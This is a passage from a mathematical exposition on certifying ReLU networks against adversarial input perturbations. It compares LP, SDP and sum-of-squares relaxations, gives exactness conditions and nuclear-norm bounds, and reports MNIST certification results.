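The LP relaxation bounds each unit by a triangle. If the unit's total input $m$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the LP allows any output that is at least $\max(0,m)$ and at most the height of the line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. For a unit with a single input, the SDP replaces this line with the curve $\tfrac12\big(m+\sqrt{(l+u)m-lu}\big)$, which coincides with the line when $l=-u$ and otherwise lies above it. With $l=-1$ and $u=4$, for example, the SDP allows an output of 1 at $m=0$, while the LP allows only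 0.8. When $|l|$ is much larger than $u$, the SDP also overestimates the unit's largest output. With $l=-8$ and $u=1$, its bound is about 1.45, although the output cannot exceed 1.

So for a single unit, the LP is at least as tight as the SDP. The LP's upper line is linear in the entries of $P$, so one can add it to the SDP, and the combined relaxation is at least as tight as either alone.

### What joint reasoning adds

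The SDP gains its advantage when several units depend on the same inputs. Take the two-unit network of the previous section,

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

with the objective $z_1+z_2$ and each input between $-1$ and $1$. The true maximum is 2.

In the LP, each unit's total input ranges from $-2$ to $2$, so its output is at most 1 plus half its total input. The two total inputs add up to $2x_1$, so $z_1+z_2\le2+x_1$, and the LP's maximum is 3.

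For the SDP, adding the sphere bounds of the two units gives

$$\langle z_1+z_2,e\rangle\;\le\;\langle x_1,e\rangle+\tfrac12\big(\|x_1+x_2\|+\|x_1-x_2\|\big).$$

The parallelogram law says that $\|x_1+x_2\|^2+\|x_1-x_2\|^2=2\|x_1\|^2+2\|x_2\|^2$, which is at most 4. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$. The SDP value is thus at most $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, and $x_1=e$ with $x_2$ a unit vector perpendicular to $e$ attains it. (The values of these inputs are 1 and 0. That is an optimal attack, even though the relaxation isn't exact.)

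The same inequality would give the LP bound of 3 if both vectors could have length 2. Each can, but not both at once, because if $x_1+x_2$ has length 2, then $x_1=x_2$ and their difference is zero. The LP does not capture this trade-off because it treats the units separately.

The effect is just as clear when the input is fixed at $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The LP allows $z_1=1.5$ and $z_2=1$ together, but in the SDP, raising $z_1$ to 1.5 forces $z_2$ to 0. In wide layers with random weights, the LP's disadvantage grows with the number of inputs and units, as the next section shows.

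The gradient certificate and the new SDP give the same value at the origin but differ elsewhere. At the input $(-3,0)$, the gradient certificate allows a change of 2.41, while the new SDP bounds the output by $\tfrac13$. The LP gives the exact answer, 0, because neither unit can activate inside the box.

### Several layers

A deeper network repeats the same conditions for each layer. Let $x^0$ be the input and $x^1,\dots,x^L$ the outputs of the hidden layers. One matrix $P$ now represents all products of the entries of $(1,x^0,\dots,x^L)$, and $P_i$ and $P_{i,k}$ denote its blocks for $x^i$ and for the products of $x^i$ with $x^k$. The SDP maximises $c^\top P_L$ subject to $P_{11}=1$, $P\succeq0$ and, for each layer $i=1,\dots,L$,

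$$\begin{aligned}&P_i\ge0,\qquad P_i\ge W^{i-1}P_{i-1},\qquad \mathrm{diag}(P_{i,i})=\mathrm{diag}(W^{i-1}P_{i-1,i}),\\ &\mathrm{diag}(P_{i-1,i-1})\le(l^{i-1}+u^{i-1})\odot P_{i-1}-l^{i-1}\odot u^{i-1}.\end{aligned}$$

For $i=1$, the last condition describes the attacker's box. For later layers it uses bounds on the hidden activations, which one has to compute beforehand. Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic: a unit's total input is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight at its lower limit. One then applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting interval. (Their printed formula omits this last step. Without it, the bounds of a unit that is always inactive would exclude its actual output, 0.)

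The SDP would still be valid without the bounds on hidden activations, but much weaker. These bounds keep the vectors of one layer short, and those vectors determine the spheres of the next. If we apply the ReLU twice to an input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the second application changes nothing, so the output at $x=0$ is 0. At that input, the SDP allows an output of up to 0.5 after one layer. After two layers, it allows up to 0.60 with the bound $0\le x^1\le1$ and 0.65 without it. In the MNIST experiments, the SDP certified fewer than 10% of the images when the intermediate bounds were left out.

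The bounds can also cause numerical trouble. If a unit is always inactive, both of its bounds are 0, so the corresponding diagonal entry of $P$ must be zero. Interior-point solvers rely on feasible matrices with only positive eigenvalues, but then no feasible $P$ has this property. Removing the inactive units before lifting avoids this case.

### Certifying networks trained in other ways

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the SDP on 1,000 random MNIST test images, with a limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel. They used three fully connected networks:

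- the network with 500 hidden units from their earlier paper, trained to minimise the gradient certificate;
- a network of the same size that Wong and Kolter had trained to minimise an LP bound;
- a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, trained adversarially against PGD with a limit of 0.3 per pixel.

None of the training procedures used the new SDP. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded and the share that each method failed to certify.

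| | Trained on the gradient certificate | Trained on the LP bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Not certified by the SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Not certified by the LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Not certified by the gradient certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The SDP's advantage was clearest on the third network, where it proved that no attack within the limit could cause errors on more than 18% of the images. The LP could not certify any image for that network, and the gradient certificate does not apply to networks with more than one hidden layer. For each of the other two networks, the SDP also improved on the bound that the network had been trained to minimise, though for the LP-trained network the difference was only about 20 images.

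The LP is exact when no ReLU can switch between active and inactive inside the box. In the LP-trained network, about 20% of the hidden units could switch on a typical image, compared with 75% in the network trained on the gradient certificate. The LP therefore does well on its own network because training left few units that could switch. The SDP is useful even when many units can switch, at least on networks trained for robustness in some way. The experiments did not include a network with ordinary training.

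On the PGD-trained network, the true worst-case error lies between 9% and 18%. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how close PGD came to changing each label. After the attack, the correct score exceeded the best wrong score by 4.5 on average for certified images, but by only 1.2 for uncertified ones. They suggest that a stronger attack might fool the network on some of the uncertified images. The small margins fit this explanation, but they don't rule out a loose relaxation, because a bound that is too high will also fail to certify images with small margins first.

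Exact search methods were also improving at the time. Tjeng and Tedrake applied mixed-integer programming, which branches over the states of the ReLUs, to the network trained on the gradient certificate. This left 30% of the images uncertified, compared with 20% for the SDP. On convolutional counterparts of the other two networks, they reported certified errors of 4.4% and 7.2%. These errors are lower than any in the table, but they were measured on different and better networks.

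The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the LP took about 5 minutes. For the PGD-trained network, $P$ has 1,135 rows. A later section covers faster solvers.

### When is the lifted network exact?

If the optimal $P$ has rank one, all its vectors are multiples of $e$, and its first column contains an optimal attack and the activations it produces. In the two-unit network, whether the relaxation is tight depends on the perturbation set. If we replace the box with the Euclidean ball of radius 1, the input condition becomes $\|x_1\|^2+\|x_2\|^2\le1$. The two lengths in the sphere bound then add up to at most 2, and the SDP value falls to 2, the true maximum over the ball. The only optimal solution has $x_1=e$ and $x_2=0$, so $P$ has rank one.

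*SDP-CROWN* (2025) lifts ReLUs another way for Euclidean budgets. It writes each unit's total input as the difference between a positive part and a negative part whose product is zero, and gives each unit its own 3 by 3 matrix. The Euclidean ball then couples the units through a single limit on the sum of their squares. This version also gives 2 on the two-unit network, with far smaller matrices.

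Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove exactness in three cases, each under further conditions: a single unit, one hidden layer with inputs from an ellipsoid, and one hidden layer with inputs from a box and a diagonal weight matrix. With a diagonal matrix, each unit has its own input, so the last case reduces to single units. Even a single unit needs conditions, as the earlier example with inputs from $-8$ to $1$ showed. One of their lemmas excludes that example by assuming that the unit has no bias and that its input range has a nonnegative midpoint.

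Their results concern DeepSDP, a verification method by Fazlyab and others that is the dual of a lifted problem much like the one above. It adds an inequality for each pair of units,

$$(z_i-z_j)\big(z_i-z_j-(a_i-a_j)\big)\le0 ,$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the total inputs. A similar inequality made one version of LipSDP invalid, but this one compares the values of two units at the same input. It always holds, because a ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1. It doesn't help on the two-unit network with a box, since the SDP's optimal vectors already satisfy it.

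### A projection onto a hyperbola

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, gives a geometric test for exactness. The attack problem is slightly different. Instead of doing the most damage within a budget, the attacker looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input $\hat x$ that brings the network's output within distance $\rho$ of a target $\hat z$:

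$$\min_x\|x-\hat x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-\hat z\|\le\rho .$$

Zhang calls this the least-squares restriction. Because it is a minimisation, its relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of the change.

Start with one unit, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and suppose $\hat z>\rho>0$. If the input already lies below $\hat z-\rho$, the best attack raises it to exactly $\hat z-\rho$. In the relaxation, the input is a vector $x$ and the output lies in the ball of radius $\|x\|/2$ around $x/2$. (Zhang relaxes the ReLU equation to $z(z-x)\le0$, which permits the inside of the sphere as well.) The output can come within $\rho$ of $\hat ze$ if

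$$\|2\hat ze-x\|-\|x\|\le2\rho .$$

The boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola with foci at $0$ and $2\hat ze$. The relaxation looks for the point of the region closest to $\hat xe$, and it is exact if that point is the tip of the branch, $(\hat z-\rho)e$, which lies on the axis. Whether it is depends on how sharply the hyperbola bends. Its radius of curvature at the tip is $(\hat z^2-\rho^2)/\rho$, and the tip is the unique closest point as long as $\hat xe$ is less than this far away. The condition simplifies to

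$$\hat z-\hat x<\hat z^2/\rho .$$

For a target of 1 and an input of $-2$, the relaxation is exact for $\rho$ below $\tfrac13$ and loose from there up to 1. At $\rho=0.8$, the attacker must change the input by 2.2, but the relaxation certifies a lower bound of only 1.70, attained at a point off the axis. From $\rho=1$ on, the original output of 0 is close enough to the target, and the relaxation correctly gives zero.

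For a whole layer, Zhang proves exactness when the output is already close enough, or when $\rho$ is small relative to the smallest entry of the target and the input isn't too far away. With $\hat z_{\min}$ for that entry, the conditions are

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty .$$

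The assumptions are fairly restrictive, though Zhang describes them as mild. Every hidden unit must be active in the target, and $WW^\top$ must be invertible, so the layer can't have more units than inputs. Since $\kappa$ is at least 1, $\rho$ must be less than a quarter of the smallest target entry.

In practice the relaxation does better on a single layer than the theorem guarantees. Zhang solved 1,000 instances for the first layer of a convolutional MNIST network, using the layer's output on another image as the target. This layer has more outputs than inputs, so the theorem's second case does not apply. The relaxation still had a 100% success rate, with success defined as the solution's largest eigenvalue exceeding the second by a factor of 1,000. With two or more layers the rate was 0%, except in the trivial case where the original output already meets the target. The special-purpose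 algorithm used for these instances could in principle miss a rank-one solution, but tests with a standard solver on a smaller network showed the same contrast.

Applying the ReLU twice explains it. The function is still $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the best attack is unchanged, but the relaxation contains an extra vector $z$ for the intermediate value. With one layer, $z$ has to lie in the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat ze$. With two, $z$ is the input of the last ReLU, so it only has to lie in the region bounded by the hyperbola. For a given $z$ and a negative $\hat x$, the cheapest input costs

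$$\|z\|+|\hat x|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and $e$. Tilting $z$ away from $e$ lowers the second term. On the ball it also makes $z$ noticeably longer, but the hyperbola bends around the origin, so there the length grows much more slowly. Minimising the cost shows how far below zero the input may lie before exactness fails:

$$|\hat x|<\hat z\,\frac{\hat z-\rho}{\rho}\ \ \text{(one layer)},\qquad |\hat x|<\hat z\,\frac{\hat z-\rho}{\hat z+\rho}\ \ \text{(two layers)}.$$

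For a target $\hat z=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, these limits are 9 for one layer and about 0.82 for two. At $\hat x=-2$, the one-layer relaxation gives the correct distance, 2.9, but the two-layer relaxation gives only 2.61. A small enough $\rho$ removes the problem for one layer, but the two-layer limit never exceeds $\hat z$.

An attacker changes a label by moving the output across a flat boundary between two classes. Zhang treats the region beyond this boundary as a ball of infinite radius, so the relaxation for the label problem is usually loose too. A loose solution may still contain a good attack. On a network with 50 hidden units and images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, Zhang used finite radii $\rho$ and took the perturbation from the first column of the solution. For $\rho$ between 0.4 and 60, the relaxation was not exact and the perturbation missed the target ball, but it always changed the label.

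### Certificates from sums of squares

A larger SDP can close some of these gaps. Suppose we want to prove that an output $f$ never exceeds $\gamma$. Write the constraints as polynomial inequalities $g_i\ge0$ and equations $h_j=0$, and look for an identity

$$\gamma-f=\sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_ig_i+\sum_j\tau_jh_j ,$$

in which every $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials and the $\tau_j$ are arbitrary polynomials. At any allowed point the right-hand side is non-negative, so the identity is a certificate. A sum-of-squares relaxation of order $\omega$ allows terms of degree up to $2\omega$ and finds the smallest $\gamma$ with an SDP. Order 1, with the box written as quadratic inequalities, is the dual of the SDP above. Higher orders can only tighten the bound.

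Order 2 already repairs the single unit. Let its total input $x$ lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, and let $p=z/u$ and $n=(z-x)/|l|$ be its positive and negative parts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The LP's upper line is the inequality $1-p-n\ge0$. Since $pn=0$,

$$1-p-n=(1-p-n)^2+p(1-p)^2+p^2(1-p)+n(1-n)^2+n^2(1-n).$$

The first term is a square, and the others are squares multiplied by $p$, $n$, $1-p$ or $1-n$. The factors $p$ and $n$ come directly from the constraints. If we drop multiples of $pn$, $p^2(1-p)$ equals $p^2(u-x)/u$, and the last term works the same way. So order 2 always recovers the exact triangle, including for the range from $-8$ to $1$, where order 1 gave 1.45 instead of 1.

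The price is size. For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the matrix at order 2 has 826,255 rows. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, therefore split the certificate into small blocks and ask when nothing is lost. They first remove every unit that is always active or always inactive in the box. They then link two of the remaining, undecided units whenever both depend on a common input coordinate. Their theorem says that the order-2 relaxation is exact for a one-layer network under four conditions:

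- each undecided unit either satisfies one of their earlier single-unit conditions or belongs to a linked pair;
- no unit has links to more than one other unit;
- in each linked pair, the shared inputs affect both units through a single number, and whatever its value, each unit's private inputs can still switch that unit on or off;
- within each pair, any direct dependence of the objective on the inputs goes through this shared number and the private contributions to the two units.

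The main step of the proof is geometric. When the number shared by a linked pair of units is fixed, the units are independent and each has its own triangle. Azuma and colleagues show that the triangles at the two extreme values of that number determine the whole convex set of possible outputs, so certificates for the separate units combine into one for the pair.

They illustrate the theorem with four inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and the output

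$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12u_1+u_2)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-\tfrac12u_1+u_3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u_4)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2+2).$$

The last unit is always active. The first two share $u_1$, and the third shares no variable with them. The maximum is 6.5, at $(-1,1,1,-1)$, and a numerical solver found an order-2 certificate for it with an error of about $10^{-8}$. Order 1 isn't exact here, even after removing the last unit, because tilting the vectors slightly away from $e$ gives a value of about 6.509.

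The conditions exclude most networks in use. In a fully connected layer every unit depends on every input, so no unit has private inputs and the theorem covers at most one undecided unit. The theorem also doesn't cover the two-unit network from earlier in this section, and no finite order gives that network's exact maximum of 2. The quantity $2-z_1-z_2$ is zero along the edge $x_1=1$ of the box. A step of size $s$ inwards from the middle of this edge raises it by $2s$, and only the certificate term with $1-x_1$ can match this increase. The multiplier of that term must therefore equal 2 along the edge and, by continuity, at the corner $(1,1)$. But a step from that corner to $(1-s,1)$ raises $2-z_1-z_2$ by only $s$. No polynomial multiplier can satisfy both requirements, so the bound approaches 2 as the order increases but never reaches it.

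The same kind of conflict suggests that the theorem is too broad for units that stand alone. Azuma and colleagues apply their single-unit result to a unit with any number of inputs from a box, whereas the 2025 paper covers boxes only for diagonal weights. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+2)$$

with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The second unit is always active, so only one unit is undecided. The output has its maximum, $-1$, along the two edges $u_1=-1$ and $u_2=1$. An exact certificate would need a multiplier for $1+u_1$ that equals 1 on the first edge and 0 on the second, although the edges meet at $(-1,1)$. The single-unit identity above avoids the conflict if the objective depends on the inputs only through the unit's total input, so adding this condition for units that stand alone would repair that part of the theorem. Azuma and colleagues leave open what happens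 when a unit has several links, when links form cycles, and when two units share inputs through more than one number.

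## How does nuclear-norm duality bound the lifted problem?

When the damage is bilinear in two groups of variables, the optimum of the lifted problem is bounded above by a singular value times the sizes of the two groups. We can therefore bound the relaxation's value without solving it and see how it grows with layer width. The proof uses two nuclear-norm inequalities.

### Trace duality

For two matrices $M$ and $Z$ of the same shape, the inner product $\langle M,Z\rangle$ is the trace of $M^\top Z$, and

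$$\operatorname{tr}(M^\top Z)\;\le\;\|M\|\,\|Z\|_* ,$$

where $\|M\|$ is the spectral norm and $\|Z\|_*$ the nuclear norm. To prove this, write $Z=\sum_k\sigma_kp_kq_k^\top$ with singular values $\sigma_k$ and singular vectors $p_k$ and $q_k$ of length one. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}(M^\top Z)=\sum_k\sigma_k\,p_k^\top Mq_k\;\le\;\sum_k\sigma_k\|M\| ,$$

because $Mq_k$ has length at most $\|M\|$, and its inner product with a unit vector can't exceed its length.

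Equality requires $p_k^\top Mq_k=\|M\|$ for every $k$ with $\sigma_k>0$, so each $p_k$ and $q_k$ must be a matching pair of top singular vectors of $M$. If $\sigma_1(M)>\sigma_2(M)$, equality holds exactly when $Z$ is a non-negative multiple of $u_1v_1^\top$. For the matrix $A$ of the earlier sections, one such $Z$ has rows $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. The trace is 30 and the nuclear norm of $Z$ is $\sqrt{20}$, so their ratio is $30/\sqrt{20}=\sqrt{45}$, the spectral norm of $A$.

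A single attack $\delta$ with output weights $y$ gives the rank-one matrix $Z=y\delta^\top$, whose nuclear norm is $\|y\|_2\|\delta\|_2$. For such matrices, trace duality only restates the singular-vector theorem. Lifting also permits matrices of higher rank, so we need a separate bound on their nuclear norm.

### The off-diagonal block

In a lifted bilinear problem, $Z$ is a block of a larger positive semidefinite matrix, and the traces of the diagonal blocks limit it:

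$$\begin{pmatrix}X&Z\\Z^\top&Y\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\|Z\|_*\le\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}X\;\operatorname{tr}Y} .$$

If all the blocks are single numbers, this is the familiar condition $z^2\le xy$. For the general case, take the singular vectors of $Z$ again and test the large matrix on the vector $(a\,p_k,\,-b\,q_k)$. For all numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a^2\,p_k^\top Xp_k-2ab\,\sigma_k+b^2\,q_k^\top Yq_k\;\ge\;0 ,$$

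which is possible only if $\sigma_k^2\le(p_k^\top Xp_k)(q_k^\top Yq_k)$. Taking square roots, summing over $k$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_k\sigma_k\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_kp_k^\top Xp_k}\,\sqrt{\sum_kq_k^\top Yq_k}\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}X\;\operatorname{tr}Y} .$$

The last step holds because the $p_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $X$ has no negative eigenvalue, and likewise for the $q_k$ and $Y$.

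*Toward Instance-Optimal State Certification With Incoherent Measurements* (2021), a paper on testing quantum states, proves the same inequality by rotating the blocks until $Z$ is diagonal. A quantum state is a positive semidefinite matrix of trace one. If a diagonal block of this matrix has a small trace $\eta$, the off-diagonal block beside it has nuclear norm at most $\sqrt\eta$.

### One singular value for any bilinear attack

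Suppose the attacker maximises $y^\top J\delta$, where $J$ has $k$ rows and $n$ columns. Lifting replaces the products $y_i\delta_j$ by a block $Z$, with $X$ for the products of the $y$'s and $Y$ for those of the $\delta$'s. The two inequalities give

$$\langle J,Z\rangle\;\le\;\|J\|\,\|Z\|_*\;\le\;\|J\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}X\;\operatorname{tr}Y} .$$

If $y$ has length at most one and $\delta$ lies in the ball, the traces are at most $1$ and $\varepsilon^2$, so the bound is $\varepsilon\|J\|$. The top singular vectors of $J$ attain this bound. If each $y_i$ is between $-1$ and $1$ and $\delta$ lies in the box, the traces are at most $k$ and $n\varepsilon^2$, so the bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt{nk}\,\|J\|$.

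For the outputs $\delta_1+\delta_2$ and $\delta_1-\delta_2$ from the discussion of Grothendieck's constant, both singular values of $J$ are $\sqrt2$, so the bound for $\varepsilon=1$ is $2\sqrt2$. This equals the SDP value, but the true maximum is 2. The singular value bounds the relaxation, so any gap between the relaxation and the best attack remains.

### Lemma 1, line by line

Raghunathan and colleagues applied the two inequalities to their SDP for ReLU networks. Their Lemma 1 concerns one hidden layer with $d$ inputs, weight matrix $W$ and output weights $c$. The clean input is 0, each coordinate may move by up to $\varepsilon=1$, and the units have no biases. Then

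$$f_{\mathrm{SDP}}\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\|W\|\,\|c\|_2 .$$

In the lifted matrix, $P_x$ and $P_z$ represent the inputs and the hidden outputs, and $P_{xx}$, $P_{xz}$ and $P_{zz}$ represent their products. Let $h=\operatorname{tr}P_{zz}$, the lifted version of the squared length of the hidden layer's output.

1. The objective satisfies $c^\top P_z\le\|c\|_2\|P_z\|_2$, by Cauchy–Schwarz.
2. Since $P\succeq0$ and its corner entry is 1, the matrix $P_{zz}-P_zP_z^\top$ is positive semidefinite. Its trace is therefore non-negative, so $\|P_z\|_2^2\le h$.
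3. The lifted ReLU equations are $\mathrm{diag}(P_{zz})=\mathrm{diag}(WP_{xz})$. Adding them up gives $h=\operatorname{tr}(WP_{xz})$.
4. Trace duality gives $\operatorname{tr}(WP_{xz})\le\|W\|\,\|P_{xz}\|_*$.
5. The block inequality gives $\|P_{xz}\|_*\le\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}P_{xx}}\,\sqrt h$.
6. The limits on the inputs make each diagonal entry of $P_{xx}$ at most 1, so $\operatorname{tr}P_{xx}\le d$.

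Together, steps 3 to 6 imply $h\le\|W\|\sqrt d\,\sqrt h$. Dividing by $\sqrt h$ gives $\sqrt h\le\sqrt d\,\|W\|$, and the lemma then follows from steps 1 and 2.

The quantity $h$ appears on both sides because a ReLU's squared output equals its output times its total input. In the network without lifting, this means $z_i^2=z_ia_i$ for each unit, where $a=Wx$ is the vector of total inputs. Summing over units gives $\|z\|_2^2=z^\top Wx\le\|z\|_2\|W\|\|x\|_2$, so $\|z\|_2\le\|W\|\sqrt d$. The lifted proof follows the same steps but uses the two nuclear-norm inequalities in place of the ordinary bound on $z^\top Wx$.

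### Never worse than the plain spectral bound

Under the lemma's assumptions the clean margin is 0, so the right-hand side is the spectral bound from the section on two-layer networks. The SDP bound is therefore never worse than the spectral bound.

The lemma's conclusion holds for every input and budget, and with biases. We can show this using the inequalities $P_z\ge0$ and $P_z\ge WP_x$, which the lemma's proof doesn't use. That proof doesn't extend directly to other inputs. If the clean input $\bar x$ is an image with many bright pixels, $\operatorname{tr}P_{xx}$ can be far larger than $d\varepsilon^2$, and the proof bounds the whole output instead of its change.

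In the vector picture of the previous section, each input is a vector $x_j=\bar x_je+\xi_j$ with $\|\xi_j\|\le\varepsilon$, where $e$ represents the constant 1. Write $\hat a_i$ for unit $i$'s total input at $\bar x$, $\hat z_i=\max(\hat a_i,0)$ for its clean output, and $z_i=\hat z_ie+\zeta_i$ for its vector in the relaxation. The vector $a_i$ of its total input differs from $\hat a_ie$ by $\alpha_i=\sum_jW_{ij}\xi_j$. Multiplying out and using the ReLU equation gives

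$$\langle\zeta_i,\,\alpha_i-\zeta_i\rangle=\max(-\hat a_i,0)\,\langle z_i,e\rangle+\hat z_i\,\langle z_i-a_i,e\rangle\;\ge\;0 .$$

The two inequalities of the relaxation make both terms on the right non-negative. It follows that $\sum_i\|\zeta_i\|^2\le\sum_i\langle\zeta_i,\alpha_i\rangle$, which can replace step 3. The remaining steps then apply to the changes $\xi$ and $\zeta$, and they yield

$$f_{\mathrm{SDP}}\;\le\;f(\bar x)+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|W\|\,\|c\|_2 .$$

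In a deeper network, we can repeat the argument for each layer, using one layer's $\zeta$'s as the next layer's $\xi$'s. So for any number of layers, the SDP is at least as tight as the certificate obtained by multiplying the layers' spectral norms.

The same reasoning shows that the older gradient certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues can never be looser than the spectral bound either. In its lifted form, the free slope of hidden unit $i$ becomes a vector of length at most 1. After we multiply this vector by the output weight $v_i$, the squared lengths over all units add up to at most $\|v\|_2^2$. The signs contribute $d$ vectors of length at most 1. The bound for bilinear attacks then gives $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|W\|\,\|v\|_2$. (This concerns the optimum of the SDP. The dual with badly chosen variables can be looser, as it was in the two-unit example.)

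### Random weights

Raghunathan and colleagues use the lemma in their Proposition 1 to separate the SDP from the LP relaxation. They keep the lemma's assumptions and take $m$ hidden units whose weights are independent random signs, with every output weight equal to 1.

For the LP, each unit's total input ranges from $-d$ to $d$, since its $d$ weights all have absolute value 1. The upper line of the LP's triangle runs from $(-d,0)$ to $(d,d)$ and has height $d/2$ above a total input of 0. So at $x=0$, where the real network outputs 0, the LP permits every unit to output $d/2$. Therefore

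$$f_{\mathrm{LP}}\ge\tfrac12md .$$

For the SDP, $\|c\|_2=\sqrt m$, and the lemma gives $\sqrt{dm}\,\|W\|$. A standard theorem on random matrices bounds $\|W\|$ by a constant times $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, except with probability at most $e^{-(m+d)}$. Hence, for some constant $\gamma$ that doesn't depend on the sizes,

$$f_{\mathrm{SDP}}\le\gamma\,(m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m) .$$

When $m=d$, the LP value grows like $d^2$ and the SDP value like $d^{3/2}$, so the ratio grows at least like $\sqrt d$. For large matrices of this kind, $\|W\|$ is close to $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, so we can take $\gamma\approx1$. For 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the LP value is then at least 196,000 and the SDP value at most about 31,500.

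The SDP also grows at the same rate as the true maximum, which the proposition doesn't mention. For any corner $x$ of the box, the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ add up to $\|Wx\|_1$. This sum averages about $0.8\,m\sqrt d$ over random corners, so some corner has an output of at least $0.4\,m\sqrt d$. Choosing each $x_j$ to match the sign of the sum of column $j$ gives an output of about $0.8\,d\sqrt m$ or more. So on large random layers, the SDP overestimates the true maximum by less than a factor of four, while the LP's error has no such limit.

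The LP fails here because it lets all the units reach their upper lines together. Random rows point in nearly perpendicular directions, so no input can achieve this. If the rows all pointed the same way, the LP would be exact. For example, when every weight is 1, $\|W\|=\sqrt{md}$, and the LP value, the lemma's bound and the true maximum are all $md$.

It is less clear how far this applies to trained networks. With input 0 and no biases, every unit is exactly at its kink, where the triangle's upper line is furthest above the true output. Changing $\varepsilon$ makes no difference, because both relaxations scale with it. In a trained network, many units are active or inactive throughout the box, and the LP is exact for those units. The proposition fits the MNIST results but doesn't predict the size of the gap for any given network.

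### A 64 by 64 Hadamard matrix

A Hadamard matrix has entries $\pm1$ and rows that are exactly perpendicular, so it gives the same contrast without any probability. For a 64 by 64 Hadamard matrix $H$, $HH^\top=64I$, and all singular values are 8. With $W=H$ and all output weights equal to 1, the lemma gives

$$f_{\mathrm{SDP}}\le\sqrt{64}\cdot8\cdot\sqrt{64}=512,\qquad f_{\mathrm{LP}}\ge\tfrac12\cdot64\cdot64=2{,}048 .$$

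Not all Hadamard matrices give the same values, and we can work out two cases in full. Both start from a 4 by 4 matrix and enlarge it twice by replacing each entry with that entry times the 4 by 4 matrix. The first starts from the matrix with $-1$ on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and every row and column of the result adds up to 8. The second starts from

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

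and ends with a first column of ones, while every other column adds up to zero.

| | Equal column sums | First column of ones |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 2,304 | 2,080 |
| Lemma 1 | 512 | 512 |
| SDP | 512 | 288 |
| True maximum | 512 | 288 |

In the first case, the attack $x=(1,\dots,1)$ gives every unit a total input of 8, so the outputs add up to 512, which is also the value of both the lemma's bound and the SDP. In the second case, the best attack gives 36 units a total input of 8 and the other 28 a total input of $-8$. The SDP is still exact, as one can check with the sphere bound of the previous section. The lemma's bound is no longer exact, because it depends only on the singular values, which are the same for both matrices.

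### When an attack attains the bound

Over the box, the displacement $\|J\delta\|_2$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\|J\|$, the spectral bound. Some attack attains this bound exactly when a top right singular vector of $J$ has entries of equal magnitude. Such a vector points to a corner of the box, so the perturbation at that corner has the greatest possible length and lies in a direction that $J$ stretches most. The matrix $A$ has this property because $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{45}\approx9.49$ is the exact value in the table of operator norms.

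For the sum of absolute output changes, the bound is tight only if the top left singular vector also has equal entries. For $A$, this vector is $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$, so the bound of $2\sqrt{45}\approx13.4$ exceeds the true maximum of 12.

When the top singular value repeats, the relaxation can reach the bound even when no attack does. In the maximum-cut triangle, the top eigenvalue is 3 and appears twice. The SDP solution combines both eigenvectors to reach the bound of 9, which is the top eigenvalue times the number of coordinates, also 3. The best choice of signs reaches only 8.

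The conditions for equality in Lemma 1 are stricter. Equality in step 2 forces every hidden vector to be a multiple of $e$, and equality in the later steps forces the same of every input vector, so the solution is an actual attack. That attack must be both a corner of the box and a top right singular vector, and $Wx$ must be a non-negative multiple of $c$. These conditions can't all hold when $c$ has entries of both signs, as it usually does when it is the difference between two classes' weights. Since $P_z\ge0$, we can tighten the lemma by setting the negative entries of $c$ to zero before taking its length.

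The spectral bound is loosest for uneven matrices. If $J$ is an $n$ by $n$ matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1, the most an attacker can gain over two boxes is 1 (with $\varepsilon=1$), but the spectral bound is $n$. The spectral norm reflects the one strong coordinate, and multiplying it by $n$ gives all the other coordinates the same weight. Tropp (2008), in *Column Subset Selection, Matrix Factorization, and Eigenvalue Optimization*, notes that the factor $n$ cannot be reduced for general matrices.

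### Rescaling rows and columns

We can remove this looseness by giving each coordinate a weight before taking the spectral norm. For positive weights $\alpha_i$ for the rows and $\beta_j$ for the columns, let

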